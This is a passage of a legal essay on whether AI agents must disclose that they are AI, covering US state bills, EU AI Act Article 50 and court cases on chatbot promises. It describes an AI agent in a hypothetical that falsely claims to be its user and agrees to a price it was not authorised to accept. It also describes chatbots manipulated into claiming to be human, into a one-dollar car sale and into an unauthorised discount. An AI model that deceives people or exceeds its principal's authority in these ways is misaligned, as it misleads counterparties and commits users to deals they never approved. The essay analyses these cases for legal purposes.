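State legislators have since concentrated on other kinds of chatbot. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 100 chatbot bills introduced in 2026. The law firm Wiley's *State Chatbot Laws Are Moving From Transparency to Risk Management* describes a wave of laws on companion chatbots, which simulate a friend or partner. Connecticut's, in force since October 2026, requires a notice at the start and again every three hours. These laws protect the person using the software, who in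 Ana's call is Ana, and she already knows that it is an AI. The Vermont General Assembly's bill *An act relating to notification of robocalls that use an artificial voice* (2026) would protect the person who answers, but it proposes a live announcement like California's for robocalls.

### Could Washington override the states?

In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December President Trump signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also directed the Commerce Department to look for state laws that compel disclosures in ways that violate the First Amendment, and the FCC to consider a federal standard for AI model disclosures that would override conflicting state rules.

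Congress, or an agency it has authorized, can override a state statute, and a court can strike one down, but an executive order cannot repeal one. By early December 2026 Congress had passed no law overriding state disclosure rules. The administration prefers less regulation. According to WilmerHale, executives of the leading AI companies met Trump at the end of September to endorse industry self-regulation, as Newsom was considering the last of California's AI bills.

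Federal law is less likely to override state rules about phone calls than most state AI laws. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act expressly lets states impose stricter requirements on artificial-voice calls within their borders. If the FCC adopted its own notice for AI callers, Maine could probably still require more for a call from Portland to Bangor. The outcome for calls between states is harder to predict. The standard described in the executive order also concerns AI models, so it might never affect what a caller must say on the phone.

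### What disclosure costs the caller

The best-known measurement of how disclosure affects sales dates from 2019. In *Machines vs. Humans*, Luo, Tong, Fang and Qu randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to receive highly structured sales calls from either software or human staff. When customers were not told they were talking to software, it sold as much as proficient staff and four times as much as inexperienced staff. Telling customers before the conversation reduced the purchase rate by about 80 per cent.

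Customers who knew they were talking to software were curt with it and thought it less knowledgeable and less empathetic, although it was just as competent. The effect was weaker among customers with experience of AI, so it should be smaller today than it was in 2019. It was also weaker when the disclosure came later in the call. That is a problem for lawmakers, because a notice at the start is most useful to the listener but hurts the caller most. AB 410 and Utah's safe harbour both put the notice at the start.

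More recent evidence is less discouraging. *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) studied 70,000 job applicants whom a recruitment firm assigned to a human interviewer, an AI voice agent or a choice between the two. Human recruiters made all the hiring decisions. Applicants interviewed by the AI received 12 per cent more job offers, and 78 per cent of those given a choice picked the AI. The study did not compare calls with and without disclosure, so it cannot replace Luo and colleagues' figure, but it shows that many people will knowingly talk to an AI when they want something from the conversation.

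People who admit to using AI may also lose some trust. In *The transparency dilemma* (2025), Schilke and Reimann found in 13 experiments that people trusted those who disclosed using AI less than those who did not. Trust fell further when someone else exposed the AI use. The experiments mostly concerned work such as grading and writing, but they are relevant to Ana because Ben could discover her use of an AI agent himself.

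None of these studies tested a consumer's AI agent that calls a business to buy something. Unlike the sellers in the 2019 experiment, Ana was offering Ben money, and a caterer with a free date has a reason to stay on the line. Some will still hang up, as some businesses did on Meta's calls, but the AI agent can then call another caterer. Hang-ups would be a bigger problem for a user who has to get through to one particular company, such as a landlord or an insurer.

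### Should Ana's AI agent have to identify itself?

The argument for a duty to disclose is that the notice takes little effort compared with the harm it can prevent. One sentence at the start of the call would have taken Ana's AI agent a few seconds and let Ben check the price with her. Contract law might compensate him afterwards, but only if he sues and wins. The distinction between consumers and businesses is also a poor guide to who needs protection. Ben is one person answering a mobile, and on this call he had less information than his customer did.

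According to the Assembly committee's analysis of AB 410, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argued that a disclosure duty on all chatbots, rather than only malicious or deceptive ones, serves no significant interest and violates the First Amendment. The committee thought both points debatable. It cited Justice Barrett's suggestion in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) that constitutional protection may weaken as software makes more of the choices, and an appeals court's observation that judges routinely uphold disclosure requirements. But it accepted that some bots might follow a person's message so closely that the person's speech rights are at stake.

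On that reasoning, Ana has a fairly weak claim. She chose the errand, but the AI agent chose the words, including the false yes. A man who types every sentence for a synthetic voice to read out has a much stronger claim. AB 410 would not have applied to him, because it covered only bots that communicate autonomously.

One practical objection to disclosure is that it could harm people who use an AI agent because phone calls go badly for them. Someone with a stammer or limited English may get a better hearing through a fluent synthetic voice, and announcing the AI could bring back the hang-ups they were trying to avoid. An exemption would reduce this harm but leave some counterparties in Ben's position. A narrower rule could let these users skip the opening notice while still prohibiting the agent from claiming to be human when asked.

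Fining users is harder to justify. Ana did not write her AI agent's opening line, may not be able to change it, and could not guarantee that the agent would answer truthfully. The Assembly committee considered an opening notice relatively simple to program, but it also described a *WIRED* test in which a customer service bot from Bland AI was easily manipulated into claiming to be human. A user has no practical way to test for that. It would also be odd to fine Ana for not disclosing in a state such as Utah, where the window company does not have to disclose until Luis asks.

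The provider can comply more easily than the user. It writes the greeting, can test the agent's answers, and can spread the cost over all its users. Google and OpenCall already open their calls with a notice, and Microsoft supported AB 410. The EU also places its basic disclosure duty on the provider. A US state could do the same and hold users liable only if they switch the notice off or tell the AI agent to lie.

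Such a law would also need someone with a reason to enforce it. A state attorney general is unlikely to investigate one call to one caterer. Of the four statutes, only Maine's expressly lets a misled person sue, and only if that person was the buyer. Letting Ben claim a fixed sum from the provider, like the $500 in the federal robocall law, would give him a reason to sue even when his loss is small.

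## The EU's Article 50: say it is AI and say for whom

The European Union already has a version of the general duty that California dropped. Article 50(1) of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, has applied since August 2, 2026. It requires providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people "are informed that they are interacting with an AI system" (European Commission, *Article 50*). The duty does not apply where the use of AI is obvious, or to certain systems that the law authorizes for fighting crime.

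Ben would be much better protected under this rule than under any of the four US statutes. It covers every "natural person", meaning a human being rather than a company, so a caterer qualifies as well as a consumer. It applies to phone calls, and to software that buys as well as software that sells. Ben would not have to ask a question or prove that anyone meant to deceive him. Article 50(5) requires that he receive the information clearly and no later than the first interaction.

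The European Commission, the EU's executive body, published its interpretation of Article 50 on July 20, 2026, in its *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems*. Under the guidelines, the duty covers software that holds a genuine two-way exchange with a person, including by phone, as Ana's AI agent plainly does. A provider cannot avoid the duty by pointing out that Ana could have followed a live transcript and stepped in.

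The duty arguably does not apply when a person types every reply and a synthetic voice speaks it, because the software only reads out that person's words. The Commission takes a similar view of speech aids for disabled people under the Act's separate rule on marking synthetic audio. The EU therefore reaches this result without the kind of special exemption that the FCC proposed.

### Paragraph 31

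The AI Act does not mention AI agents, as the law firm William Fry has pointed out. Paragraph 31 of the Commission's guidelines covers them if they can interact with people while carrying out a task, such as making bookings, negotiating, concluding contracts or executing purchases. Providers must design these agents to disclose "both their artificial nature and the person on whose behalf they are acting". The Commission reasons that people need to know who delegated the authority and who is accountable for the consequences.

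An opening such as "I'm an AI assistant calling for Ana" would meet both requirements. Ana's AI agent gave Ben the right name but hid that it was software. Google's US price checks disclose that the caller is automated but identify the person only as "a user". Paragraph 31 does not specify how precisely the AI agent must identify the person, but "a user" does not tell a business who is accountable.

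Naming the person an AI agent acts for reduces that person's privacy. If Google's price checks named the customer, one request about grooming a dog could give the owner's name to every groomer in the neighbourhood, though the owner would hire one at most. The Commission's reason for giving the name is also weak for these calls, because asking for a price commits nobody. Giving the name when the AI agent starts to book something would make more sense, but paragraph 31 does not distinguish between enquiries and deals.

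Under the paragraph, Ben would still not have learned Ana's spending limit, because the AI agent has to disclose whom it acts for but not how much it may spend. The agent also would not have had to ask Ana about the higher price. Under the guidelines, an AI agent should identify itself to its own user at key steps, such as authorisation and reporting, but this reminds the user that they are dealing with software and does not oblige the agent to seek approval.

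### Does the Act itself require the name?

Article 50(1) requires providers to make sure people are told they are interacting with an AI system. It does not require providers to disclose whom the system is acting for.

The exception for obvious cases is a further problem for the Commission's reading. If an AI agent's voice is so mechanical that nobody could take it for a human, Article 50(1) imposes no duty, so the agent doesn't have to say who sent it, even though the listener has no idea. Legislators who wanted people to learn the principal's identity would probably not have made this exception.

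The Commission is not consistent about whether the notice must say for whom the AI acts. Paragraph 35 of the guidelines, on the substance of the notice, mentions only that the speaker is not human. So does the Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, a set of questions and answers that expressly covers AI agents. *Interactive AI systems that interact directly with individuals*, a guide for providers from Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, explains the spoken notice and the duty to answer truthfully when asked but leaves out the principal.

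The text of Article 50 does not require an AI agent to say whom it acts for, but the Commission has good reasons to want such a rule. The Act's recitals, which explain its aims, list impersonation and fraud among the dangers that Article 50 should reduce. A person who negotiates with software can judge how far to trust it only if they know whose software it is. The requirement was already in the draft guidelines, according to the trade publication Forkast, so it was not a late mistake.

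In paragraph 31, the Commission also extends Article 50(1), which covers systems "intended" to interact with people, to AI agents that are merely capable of doing so. Two lawyers at the firm Stibbe note in Lexgo's *AI & Transparency series* that this goes beyond the literal text. The difference matters for a general-purpose AI agent whose user connects it to a phone service that the provider never had in mind, but hardly for a product like Clone, which exists to phone people.

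The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act. The law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act* (2026) ranks these sources in the same order. A provider therefore breaks the Act itself if its software poses as a human, but departs only from the Commission's interpretation if the software says it is AI without mentioning Ana. An authority could still order the provider to add her name. The provider could challenge the order in court, where the judges would have to decide what Article 50(1) requires. A fine for this omission alone would be hard to defend, because a penalty needs a clear basis in law.

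Most providers will probably add the name anyway, at least on calls that commit the user. It takes a few words and costs less than a lawsuit, and the Commission will enforce the Act against some of the largest providers. But Ben could not rely on paragraph 31 in court to claim a right to hear Ana's name.

### The notice on a phone call

Under the guidelines, an AI caller should say explicitly at the start of the call that it is an AI. The Commission's example is "This is an AI-powered assistant." A distinctive tone can accompany the statement but cannot replace it. Putting the information in the terms and conditions, which Ben would never see, or in an inaudible watermark is not enough either. The Commission also rejects vague references to an "assistant", so "Hi, I'm Ana's assistant" would fail because Ben would assume the assistant was a person.

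One clear notice per person is usually enough. If a restaurant host hands the phone to the manager, the AI agent should identify itself again, because the duty applies to each person's first interaction. The Commission recommends reminders during longer calls, especially after an interruption, and expects them in riskier settings such as financial advice and complaints handling.

The AI agent must also disclose what it is whenever someone asks about its nature. The Commission goes further than Utah by also requiring disclosure when the conversation suggests that the other person is likely to be confused about whether they are talking to AI. Ben's question, "Is that Ana?", would not have triggered disclosure in Utah, but it shows this kind of confusion. The agent's false yes would therefore have been a second failure, on top of the missing notice at the start.

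The exception for obvious cases would not help the provider, who must show that a reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect person would realize they were talking to software. General awareness that AI callers exist is not enough. The Commission wants the exception limited to cases that leave almost no doubt. Its examples include coding tools for professional developers and diagnostic systems for trained health professionals. Ben cooks for a living, which gives him no comparable expertise. A human-sounding voice counts against the provider, and so does an audience drawn from the general public, because it includes children and elderly people. In the listening experiments, even people who had been warned often took cloned voices for real ones.

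### Who would be responsible for Ana's call?

Suppose Ana and Ben live in the EU and the amounts are in euros, but everything else is the same. The company that supplies the AI agent is the provider, and Article 50(1) binds it. If REALLY sold Clone in Europe without a spoken notice, it would break the law, wherever it was based. It could not shift the duty to Ana by giving her a switch to turn the notice off, because the Commission expects providers to make sure people get the information whoever the user is.

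It is less clear whether the Act applies when a Texan subscriber has Clone phone a hotel in Lisbon. The Act also covers foreign providers if people in the EU use their system's output. The Commission says incidental or unforeseeable use should not be enough. But REALLY advertises calls to hotels and airlines, so it can foresee that some subscribers will call abroad. It can also detect the Portuguese country code before dialing, so it could at least play the notice on those calls.

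Ana has no duty under Article 50(1), which applies only to providers. Article 50(4), on deep fakes, applies to "deployers", meaning those who use an AI system under their own authority. They must disclose that image, audio or video content is artificial if it resembles an existing person and would falsely appear authentic. Ana's cloned voice fits that description even though the voice is her own, since the definition does not mention consent. Whether she meant to fool Ben is also irrelevant.

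Ana is exempt because the Act excludes people who use AI "in the course of a purely personal, non-professional activity". The Commission interprets this broadly. Its examples of private use include making deep fakes and spreading them on social media, so hiring a caterer for a party should easily qualify. The exclusion would apply even if Ana had told the AI agent to claim to be her. It would probably also apply if she had cloned her sister's voice, though her sister might sue under national laws that protect people's voices.

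The word "purely" limits the exclusion. If Ana works as a freelance consultant and orders lunch for her clients, she becomes a deployer. A birthday party with a few clients invited is harder to classify. A hobbyist who builds a calling agent at home may be worse off than Ana, because the exclusion removes only deployers' duties. If the hobbyist counts as having put a system into service under their own name, they are a provider, and using open-source software would not exempt them from Article 50.

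A business that has its AI agent call suppliers in a clone of its manager's voice is a deployer. The business, not the manager, has the disclosure duty, because employees acting under its instructions are not separate deployers. The business would also need a lawful basis under data protection law to copy the manager's voice. If it hires a call centre that decides on its own to use cloned voices, the call centre is the deployer.

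The deep-fake rule probably covers live calls, but this is not certain. In its discussion of marking, the Commission treats speech generated in real time as content and exempts it only under certain conditions. A company could still argue that a conversation is not "content", because the Commission's examples for the deep-fake rule, a podcast with cloned presenters and a video in which an avatar of the chief executive congratulates the staff, are both made in advance.

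If the rule applies, the company must disclose that the voice itself is artificial. A supplier who hears "This is an AI-powered assistant" in a manager's familiar voice might wonder whether the manager is joking. A sentence such as "You are hearing an AI copy of Marta's voice" would satisfy both duties.

| Who | Role under the Act | Duty on the call |
|---|---|---|
| Company that supplies the AI agent | Provider | Make it say that it is AI; mark its synthetic speech |
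| Ana, hiring for her own party | Private user | None |
| Business that calls in its manager's cloned voice | Deployer | Disclose that the voice is artificial, if the deep-fake rule covers live calls |
| Phone company that only carries the call | Neither | None |

Article 50(2) requires providers to embed a signal in synthetic audio that software can detect, and to give people who hear the audio a way to check for it. For products already on the market, this duty began on December 2, 2026 (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). The Commission allows an exception for speech that listeners hear once and nobody records, if marking is not technically feasible and the listeners know that it is AI. A provider whose software poses as Ana cannot meet that last condition. The mark would not have warned Ben, because he could not hear it, but if he had a recording of the call, he could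 use the mark later to prove that the voice was synthetic.

### Fines, complaints and enforcement so far

A provider or deployer that breaks Article 50 can be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two. A company with a turnover of €2 billion could therefore be fined up to €60 million, and a start-up with a turnover of €10 million up to €300,000. The authority has to consider how serious the breach was, whether it was deliberate and how far the company cooperated.

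Authorities can also order a company to correct, withdraw or recall a system, generally within 15 working days, according to JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies to combat deepfakes* (2026). For a calling app, an order to add a spoken notice would help people like Ben more than a fine would.

National market surveillance authorities, which also police the safety of other products, do most of the enforcement. The AI Office, part of the Commission, has sole charge of systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model and of systems within the largest online platforms and search engines. Google's calling features run on its own Gemini models, so the AI Office would supervise them if Google offered them in Europe. A small provider that uses another company's model would answer to a national authority.

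Anyone with reason to think a company has broken the rules can complain, including Ben. But he might not know where to send the complaint, because the right authority depends partly on whose model runs the AI agent. He might not even know the provider's name, since the call came from Ana's number in Ana's voice. He would have to ask her which app she had used.

Many member states were also late to notify the Commission of a single contact point for market surveillance. Only eight of the 27 had done so by March 2026, seven months after the deadline, according to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, which cites a European Parliament briefing. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, acknowledges that national governance arrangements were late.

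None of the enforcement reported by early December 2026 concerned Article 50. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) reports that on September 1 the Commission sent more than 30 AI companies information requests about safety, security and copyright. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) describes the draft rules of procedure for the AI Office's cases, which the Commission published on October 12. The Commission would have five years to impose a fine, and certain investigative steps would restart that period, up to a limit of ten years. The Commission accepted comments until November 9 and planned to adopt the rules by the end of the year. Article 50 had applied for only four months, so the lack of cases is weak evidence of how strictly authorities will apply it.

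### What the Act leaves to national law

Article 50 does not cover whether a contract is valid or who compensates a person who was misled. An authority could fine the provider while Ana's contract with Ben remained in force. Even a perfect notice at the start of the call would not prove that Ana had agreed to pay €2,600. For that, Ben would have to rely on the contract law that governs the deal, which varies by country.

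A 2012 decision by Germany's Federal Court of Justice shows what arguments might be made. An airline's automated booking system had accepted "still unknown" as the name of a second passenger. The court held that statements made through a computer system are those of the person or company using it, and that their meaning depends on how a human recipient may reasonably understand them. That helps Ben, who reasonably understood that Ana had accepted his price.

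An earlier decision by the same court helps Ana. In 2011 it held that a buyer could not enforce a sale against a woman whose partner had offered catering equipment through her eBay account without her knowledge, even though she had been careless with her password. Ana's position is weaker than that woman's because Ana herself sent the AI agent to make a deal. But she could argue that the agent's use of her identity did not authorize a price she had not approved.

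German law also gives a reason to want the principal's name, which Article 50(1) does not require. Under section 164 of the German Civil Code, a representative normally binds the principal only by acting in the principal's name. Representatives who do not make it apparent that they are acting for someone else are bound themselves. A human representative can then be sued for the debt, but software cannot be liable for it. In the US, by contrast, an ordinary legal agent can bind an undisclosed principal.

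Ben might also claim damages from the provider for breaching Article 50. Section 823(2) of the Civil Code makes anyone who breaks a law intended to protect others liable for the resulting harm. A court would first have to accept that Article 50(1) is meant to protect people from financial loss as well as to let them know they are dealing with an AI. Ben would then have to show that he would have checked the price with Ana if he had heard the notice. Even if he succeeded, he could expect to recover only his reliance loss, not his lost profit.

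EU consumer law is more generous, but it protects only consumers. If a window company's AI agent had passed for a human and misled Luis into buying, Luis could invoke the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, which prohibits misleading actions and omissions. Since 2022, member states have had to give consumers harmed by such practices access to compensation and, where relevant, a price reduction or termination of the contract. Ben sold the catering, so he is a trader and has none of these protections.

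Article 50 may help Ben most in arguing that his belief was reasonable. Since the law requires AI callers to announce themselves, a European caterer who hears no announcement has better reason than an American one to assume the caller is human. Ana could answer that she was also entitled to assume the provider had obeyed the law. If a court accepted both points, only the provider would have done anything wrong, and Ben would have no contract with it.

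## Air Canada's chatbot and promises a business did not intend

Whether Ben can recover anything depends largely on how reasonable it was for him to believe the AI agent. The best-known ruling on that point is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia, Canada, decided in February 2024. The case concerned a customer who believed an answer from the airline's chatbot.

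### The bereavement fare

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on November 11, 2022. That day Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked the support chatbot about bereavement fares, a discount for people who travel because of a death in the family. The chatbot said that passengers who had "already travelled" could still get the reduced fare if they sent in a refund form within 90 days of the ticket's issue date (*Moffatt v. Air Canada*, Civil Resolution Tribunal, 2024).

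The airline's web page on bereavement travel, which the chatbot's answer linked to, ruled out requests for the discount after the trip. A representative told Moffatt by phone that the reduced fare was about C$380 each way, but there was no evidence that the representative mentioned applying afterwards. Moffatt paid C$794.98 to fly out and C$845.38 to fly back, and applied for the discount on November 17, the day before the return flight. Air Canada refused. The following February, a representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

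### Why the airline lost

The tribunal treated the claim as one for negligent misrepresentation, a tort that makes people liable for careless false statements. Moffatt had to prove that Air Canada owed a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that it made the statement carelessly, that Moffatt reasonably relied on it, and that this caused a loss. The duty was easy to establish because Air Canada was selling a service to a consumer.

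Air Canada argued that it could not be held liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including its chatbot, but did not explain why. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called it "a remarkable submission". The famous phrase is thus Rivers's summary of the airline's argument. The argument would have been poor even if a human had given the information, since employers are ordinarily responsible for what their staff tell customers. Rivers held that the chatbot was part of the website, and that the airline was responsible for everything on it.

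The finding of carelessness has less support. Air Canada told the tribunal nothing about how its chatbot worked, and Rivers did not ask how the airline had tested it. A company that produced good test records might avoid such a finding. Rivers's finding on reliance has stronger support, because the airline could not explain why customers should trust one part of its website over another, or why they should have to check one against the other.

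The tribunal awarded C$650.88, the difference between what Moffatt paid and what the flights would have cost at the reduced fare, including taxes and charges. Interest and fees brought the total to C$812.02. The tribunal made two C$10 arithmetic errors, which left the damages C$20 lower than its own figures support.

The tribunal compensated Moffatt for a false statement about Air Canada's rules. It never asked whether the chatbot had apparent authority to grant refunds. Journalists sometimes describe the case as if the airline had to keep its chatbot's promise. Edelstein (2026), for example, writes in *BMW Dealer Forced to Pay $5,000 Extra for Used X3* that Air Canada had to honor a fare rebate. Enforcing the promise would have led to the same sum because the discount existed, and a passenger who knew the rule could have claimed it before flying.

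Suppose Air Canada had offered no bereavement fare and the chatbot had invented one. If the chatbot had answered correctly, Moffatt would have had to pay the full fare or stay home. A passenger who would have flown anyway would have lost nothing because of the mistake, and could get the discount only under a rule that made the promise itself binding, such as apparent authority.

The ruling also carries little formal weight. The tribunal hears small claims of up to C$5,000, and its decisions do not bind courts or even its own members in later cases. Moffatt had no lawyer, and an employee represented the airline. Air Canada tried to rely on its tariff, the published conditions of carriage, but did not file the relevant part, so the tribunal did not decide whether such terms could protect an airline from its chatbot's mistakes. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, a message to a mailing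 list for law academics, Hedley (2024) called the ruling a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis, but expected many similar cases. Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a legal commentary, describes the ruling as an incremental step from earlier law, which had dealt with pre-programmed tools.

### Rulings in Germany and China

A German court has since reached a similar conclusion about who is responsible for a chatbot's answers. The chatbot on the website of Aesthetify, a beauty-treatment company, described the company's managing directors, "Dr Rick" and "Dr Nick", as specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. Both are doctors, but neither holds a specialist qualification. Verbraucherzentrale NRW, the consumer association that sued, has published the judgment, which records that two of the false answers ended with an offer to book an appointment.

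Härting's *A chatbot gone astray*, a law firm's summary, reports that on May 12, 2026, the Higher Regional Court of Hamm held that the answers from Aesthetify's chatbot were the company's own conduct. Aesthetify had argued that the chatbot worked largely autonomously. The court asked whether the company was responsible for the chatbot and had enough influence over it. Aesthetify had enough influence because it could instruct the chatbot through its prompt and filter the answers by keyword.

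The court applied unfair competition law and ordered the company to stop making the statements, so nobody had to prove reliance or loss, and the case did not involve a promise. The judgment was not final in June 2026 and the court had allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, according to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026).

A Chinese case did involve a promise. A man named Liang asked a general-purpose chatbot about university admissions, and it gave him false information about a campus. When he tried to correct it, the chatbot insisted it was right, offered 100,000 yuan in compensation if it was wrong, and suggested he go to the Hangzhou Internet Court. Liang sued the provider there for 9,999 yuan. Lawyers at King & Wood Mallesons describe the ruling in CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"*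 (2026).

The court dismissed the claim in December 2025. It held that the AI could not make a binding promise itself because it is not a legal person, and that on these facts its promise was not the provider's either. The chatbot was not the provider's agent, representative or messenger, and there was no evidence that the provider had set it up to promise compensation. Liang also could not reasonably rely on the promise, because AI output is uncertain. The provider had taken reasonable care, in part by displaying conspicuous warnings about accuracy, and Liang had shown no actual loss.

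Moffatt would have lost if courts applied the point about uncertain output to every chatbot. But Air Canada put its chatbot on its website to answer questions about its flights, while Liang's provider offered a tool for writing and looking things up. A customer has much better reason to think a company stands behind what its own help desk tells them about its prices. Baker McKenzie found few US decisions that explicitly refer to AI agents, so American courts have had few chances to make this distinction.

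### Bargains that customers talked software into

In December 2023 Chris Bakke, a technology entrepreneur, opened the chatbot on the website of a Chevrolet dealership in Watsonville, California. He instructed it to agree with anything the customer said and to end each reply by calling it a legally binding offer. Then he asked to buy a Tahoe, a large SUV, for one dollar, and the chatbot agreed. The dealership did not sell him the car.

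*The Bot Gave Away the Store*, Hinojosa's article on the site of a Syracuse University law journal, describes a less blatant case that a British shop owner posted on Reddit in February 2026. A customer spent an hour persuading the shop's chatbot to create a discount and keep raising it, until it reached 80 per cent and the chatbot produced a coupon code. The checkout rejected the code, so the customer paid a deposit on an order worth thousands of pounds and typed the code into the comments. The owner cancelled the order and returned the deposit.

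Hinojosa accepts that the customer's behaviour makes this an easier case for the shop, but argues that businesses should generally be liable for their chatbots' promises under apparent authority. A company chooses the chatbot, sets its rules and can monitor it, while customers cannot tell which promises it is allowed to make. Hinojosa also thinks a standard disclaimer should not be enough to escape liability, since the company presents the chatbot as its official voice. That is persuasive for small print, but a notice in the chat window that only staff can approve discounts is different, because a customer who has read it can no longer reasonably believe that the chatbot has that power.

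Two other customers had stronger cases. Zach Giacomelli wanted to sell his used BMW X3 back to the Toronto dealership that had sold it to him. "Quinn" offered him C$27,162.79 by text message, the amount he still owed on the car. He did not know that Quinn was a chatbot. A salesperson then told him that the dealership would pay C$20,000 at most. The sales manager later said that an employee's miscommunication had led the chatbot to mistake the debt for the price. Edelstein reports that the dealership paid the higher amount after the broadcaster CBC contacted it.

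Giacomelli had asked for slightly more, and a counteroffer normally ends the original offer. But the chatbot then arranged a meeting to "lock it in", and a lawyer told CBC that Giacomelli could reasonably think they had a deal.

In Utah, Robert Brown asked his home warranty company for the maximum payout of $3,000 so he could replace his air conditioner himself. A chatbot, which he took for a person, agreed and repeatedly assured him that the payment was under way. An employee later told him that the company had been using the AI for about a week and it was giving customers wrong information. The company refused to pay but relented after a reporter contacted it, according to KSL's *What is a company's obligation when AI chatbot makes a promise*. Katie Hass, who runs Utah's consumer protection division, told the station that "the chatbot did it" would not excuse deceptive practices.

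### When is it reasonable to believe a chatbot?

Four questions help separate these cases:

| Customer | What had the business led them to expect? | How odd was the promise? | Did they induce it? | What did they spend? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moffatt | Accurate answers about fares | Not odd | No | Two full fares | Damages |
| Giacomelli | A genuine offer for his car | High but plausible | No | Nothing reported | Dealer paid |
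| Brown | A decision on his claim | Not odd | He asked for it openly | Nothing reported | Company paid |
| British shopper | Help with an order | Very | Yes, over an hour | A deposit | Order cancelled, deposit returned |
| Bakke | Help with buying a car | Absurd | Yes, by instruction | Nothing | No sale |
| Liang | General information | Very | Partly, by disputing an error | Nothing proved | Claim dismissed |

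Only Moffatt and Liang got rulings. The two companies that paid did so after journalists called, so their payments are evidence of how companies respond to bad publicity, not of what the law requires.

How much each question matters depends on the claim. A customer must have spent money to succeed in negligent misrepresentation or estoppel, but a contract can bind a company before the customer has spent anything. Brown could therefore have sued for his $3,000 even if he had not yet ordered a new air conditioner. Moffatt's claim was for negligent misrepresentation, so it would have been worth nothing without the ticket purchase.

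The stranger a promise is, the less reasonable it is to believe it. In *Leonard v. Pepsico* (1999), a Pepsi television advertisement had jokingly shown a military jet worth about $23 million as a prize for collecting points, and a man sent the company about $700,000 to claim one. A federal court held that no reasonable person could have taken the advertisement for a real offer. The promise to sell Bakke a car for a dollar was similarly hard to believe. A C$7,000 gap on a used car is more believable, since sellers have only a rough idea of what a dealer will pay.

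The hardest question is what counts as inducing the promise. Brown bargained for his payout, as customers are entitled to do, and the figure he asked for was the maximum. Bakke instead gave the software orders that a human salesperson would have ignored, so he knew the answer reflected his instruction and not the dealer's decision. The British shopper's case falls between these two. Wearing down a human assistant for an hour is legitimate, but most people would expect the assistant to ask the manager before taking 80 per cent off a large order. The checkout's rejection of the code was a further warning, and a careful buyer would have asked the shop before paying a deposit.

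### California bars one defence

Air Canada's argument would now fail in California, where defendants can no longer use their AI's autonomy as a defense. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) defines AI as a machine-based system that varies in its autonomy and infers from its input how to produce outputs, which clearly covers chatbots and voice agents built on language models.

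All other defences remain available. If Moffatt brought the claim in California, the airline could still try to prove that Moffatt would have paid the full fare anyway, that nobody could have foreseen the error, or that the company that built the chatbot was at fault. It could also blame Moffatt for not following the link. Under California's rule of comparative negligence, a claimant who bears 20 per cent of the blame for an accident recovers 80 per cent of the loss.

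The law does not create liability, so the claimant still has to prove every part of the case, such as the duty, the carelessness and the loss. The California Legislature's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025), an analysis for lawmakers, gives the example of a company that skips safety tests on navigation software, which then steers a car into a pedestrian. The pedestrian would win by proving that the testing was inadequate, whatever the software "decided".

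According to the same analysis, the law is largely preemptive because no court had tested the autonomy defence. Companies had relied on other arguments, such as free speech. The law firm Baker Botts describes the ban as narrow and says some AI developers had tried the defence. TechNet, a technology industry group, objected that the bill would stop companies from arguing foreseeability and user error, which could make them liable for any harm linked to AI, even without fault. The final text addresses most of that objection by expressly preserving evidence on foreseeability and other people's fault.

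The boundary may still be hard to draw, because a company that says "nobody could have predicted this answer" is making a permitted argument that sounds very much like the banned one. Judges could address this by asking whether the general type of mistake was foreseeable. Few companies could now claim to be surprised that a chatbot invented a refund rule, even if they could not have guessed the specific rule.

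Contract disputes are a larger gap, because AB 316 covers only claims for harm. If Brown had sued in California for his $3,000, the warranty company could probably still have argued that the chatbot had no authority to approve claims, so the company never agreed to pay.

### From the airline to Ana

AB 316 covers private users as well as companies, and Ana "used" her AI agent. If she and Ben lived in California and he sued her over the false yes, she could not defend herself by saying that the software acted autonomously. She could still argue that she had no reason to expect the false answer and that the provider was to blame for it.

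The reasoning in *Moffatt* applies less easily to Ana because she was the buyer, and the airline owed its duty of care as a seller dealing with a consumer. American law is broader on this point. Section 552 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts covers anyone who carelessly gives false information to guide others in business, either in the course of their own business or in another transaction in which they have a financial interest. Ana had a financial interest in the catering deal, and Ben was running a business.

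Ben would have to base the claim on the yes, which was a false statement of fact. The $2,600 price was a promise, and many American courts do not allow negligent misrepresentation claims based on promises. He would also have to show that he would have checked with Ana, or not bought the food, if he had known he was talking to software. Section 552B excludes his expected profit from the deal, so he could recover only the $200 of reliance loss that the deposit does not cover.

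Showing that Ana was careless would be the main obstacle. Air Canada could correct its chatbot, and Aesthetify switched its chatbot off and later brought it back with changes. Ana could give her AI agent an errand and a spending limit, but she could not edit its prompt or filter what it told Ben. Under the Hamm court's test of influence, REALLY or another provider would resemble Aesthetify more than Ana does. Hinojosa's argument that the loss should fall on whoever can best prevent it also points to the provider.

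Ben could still argue, as he would for estoppel, that Ana was careless to choose a product that poses as its user and to link her card to it.

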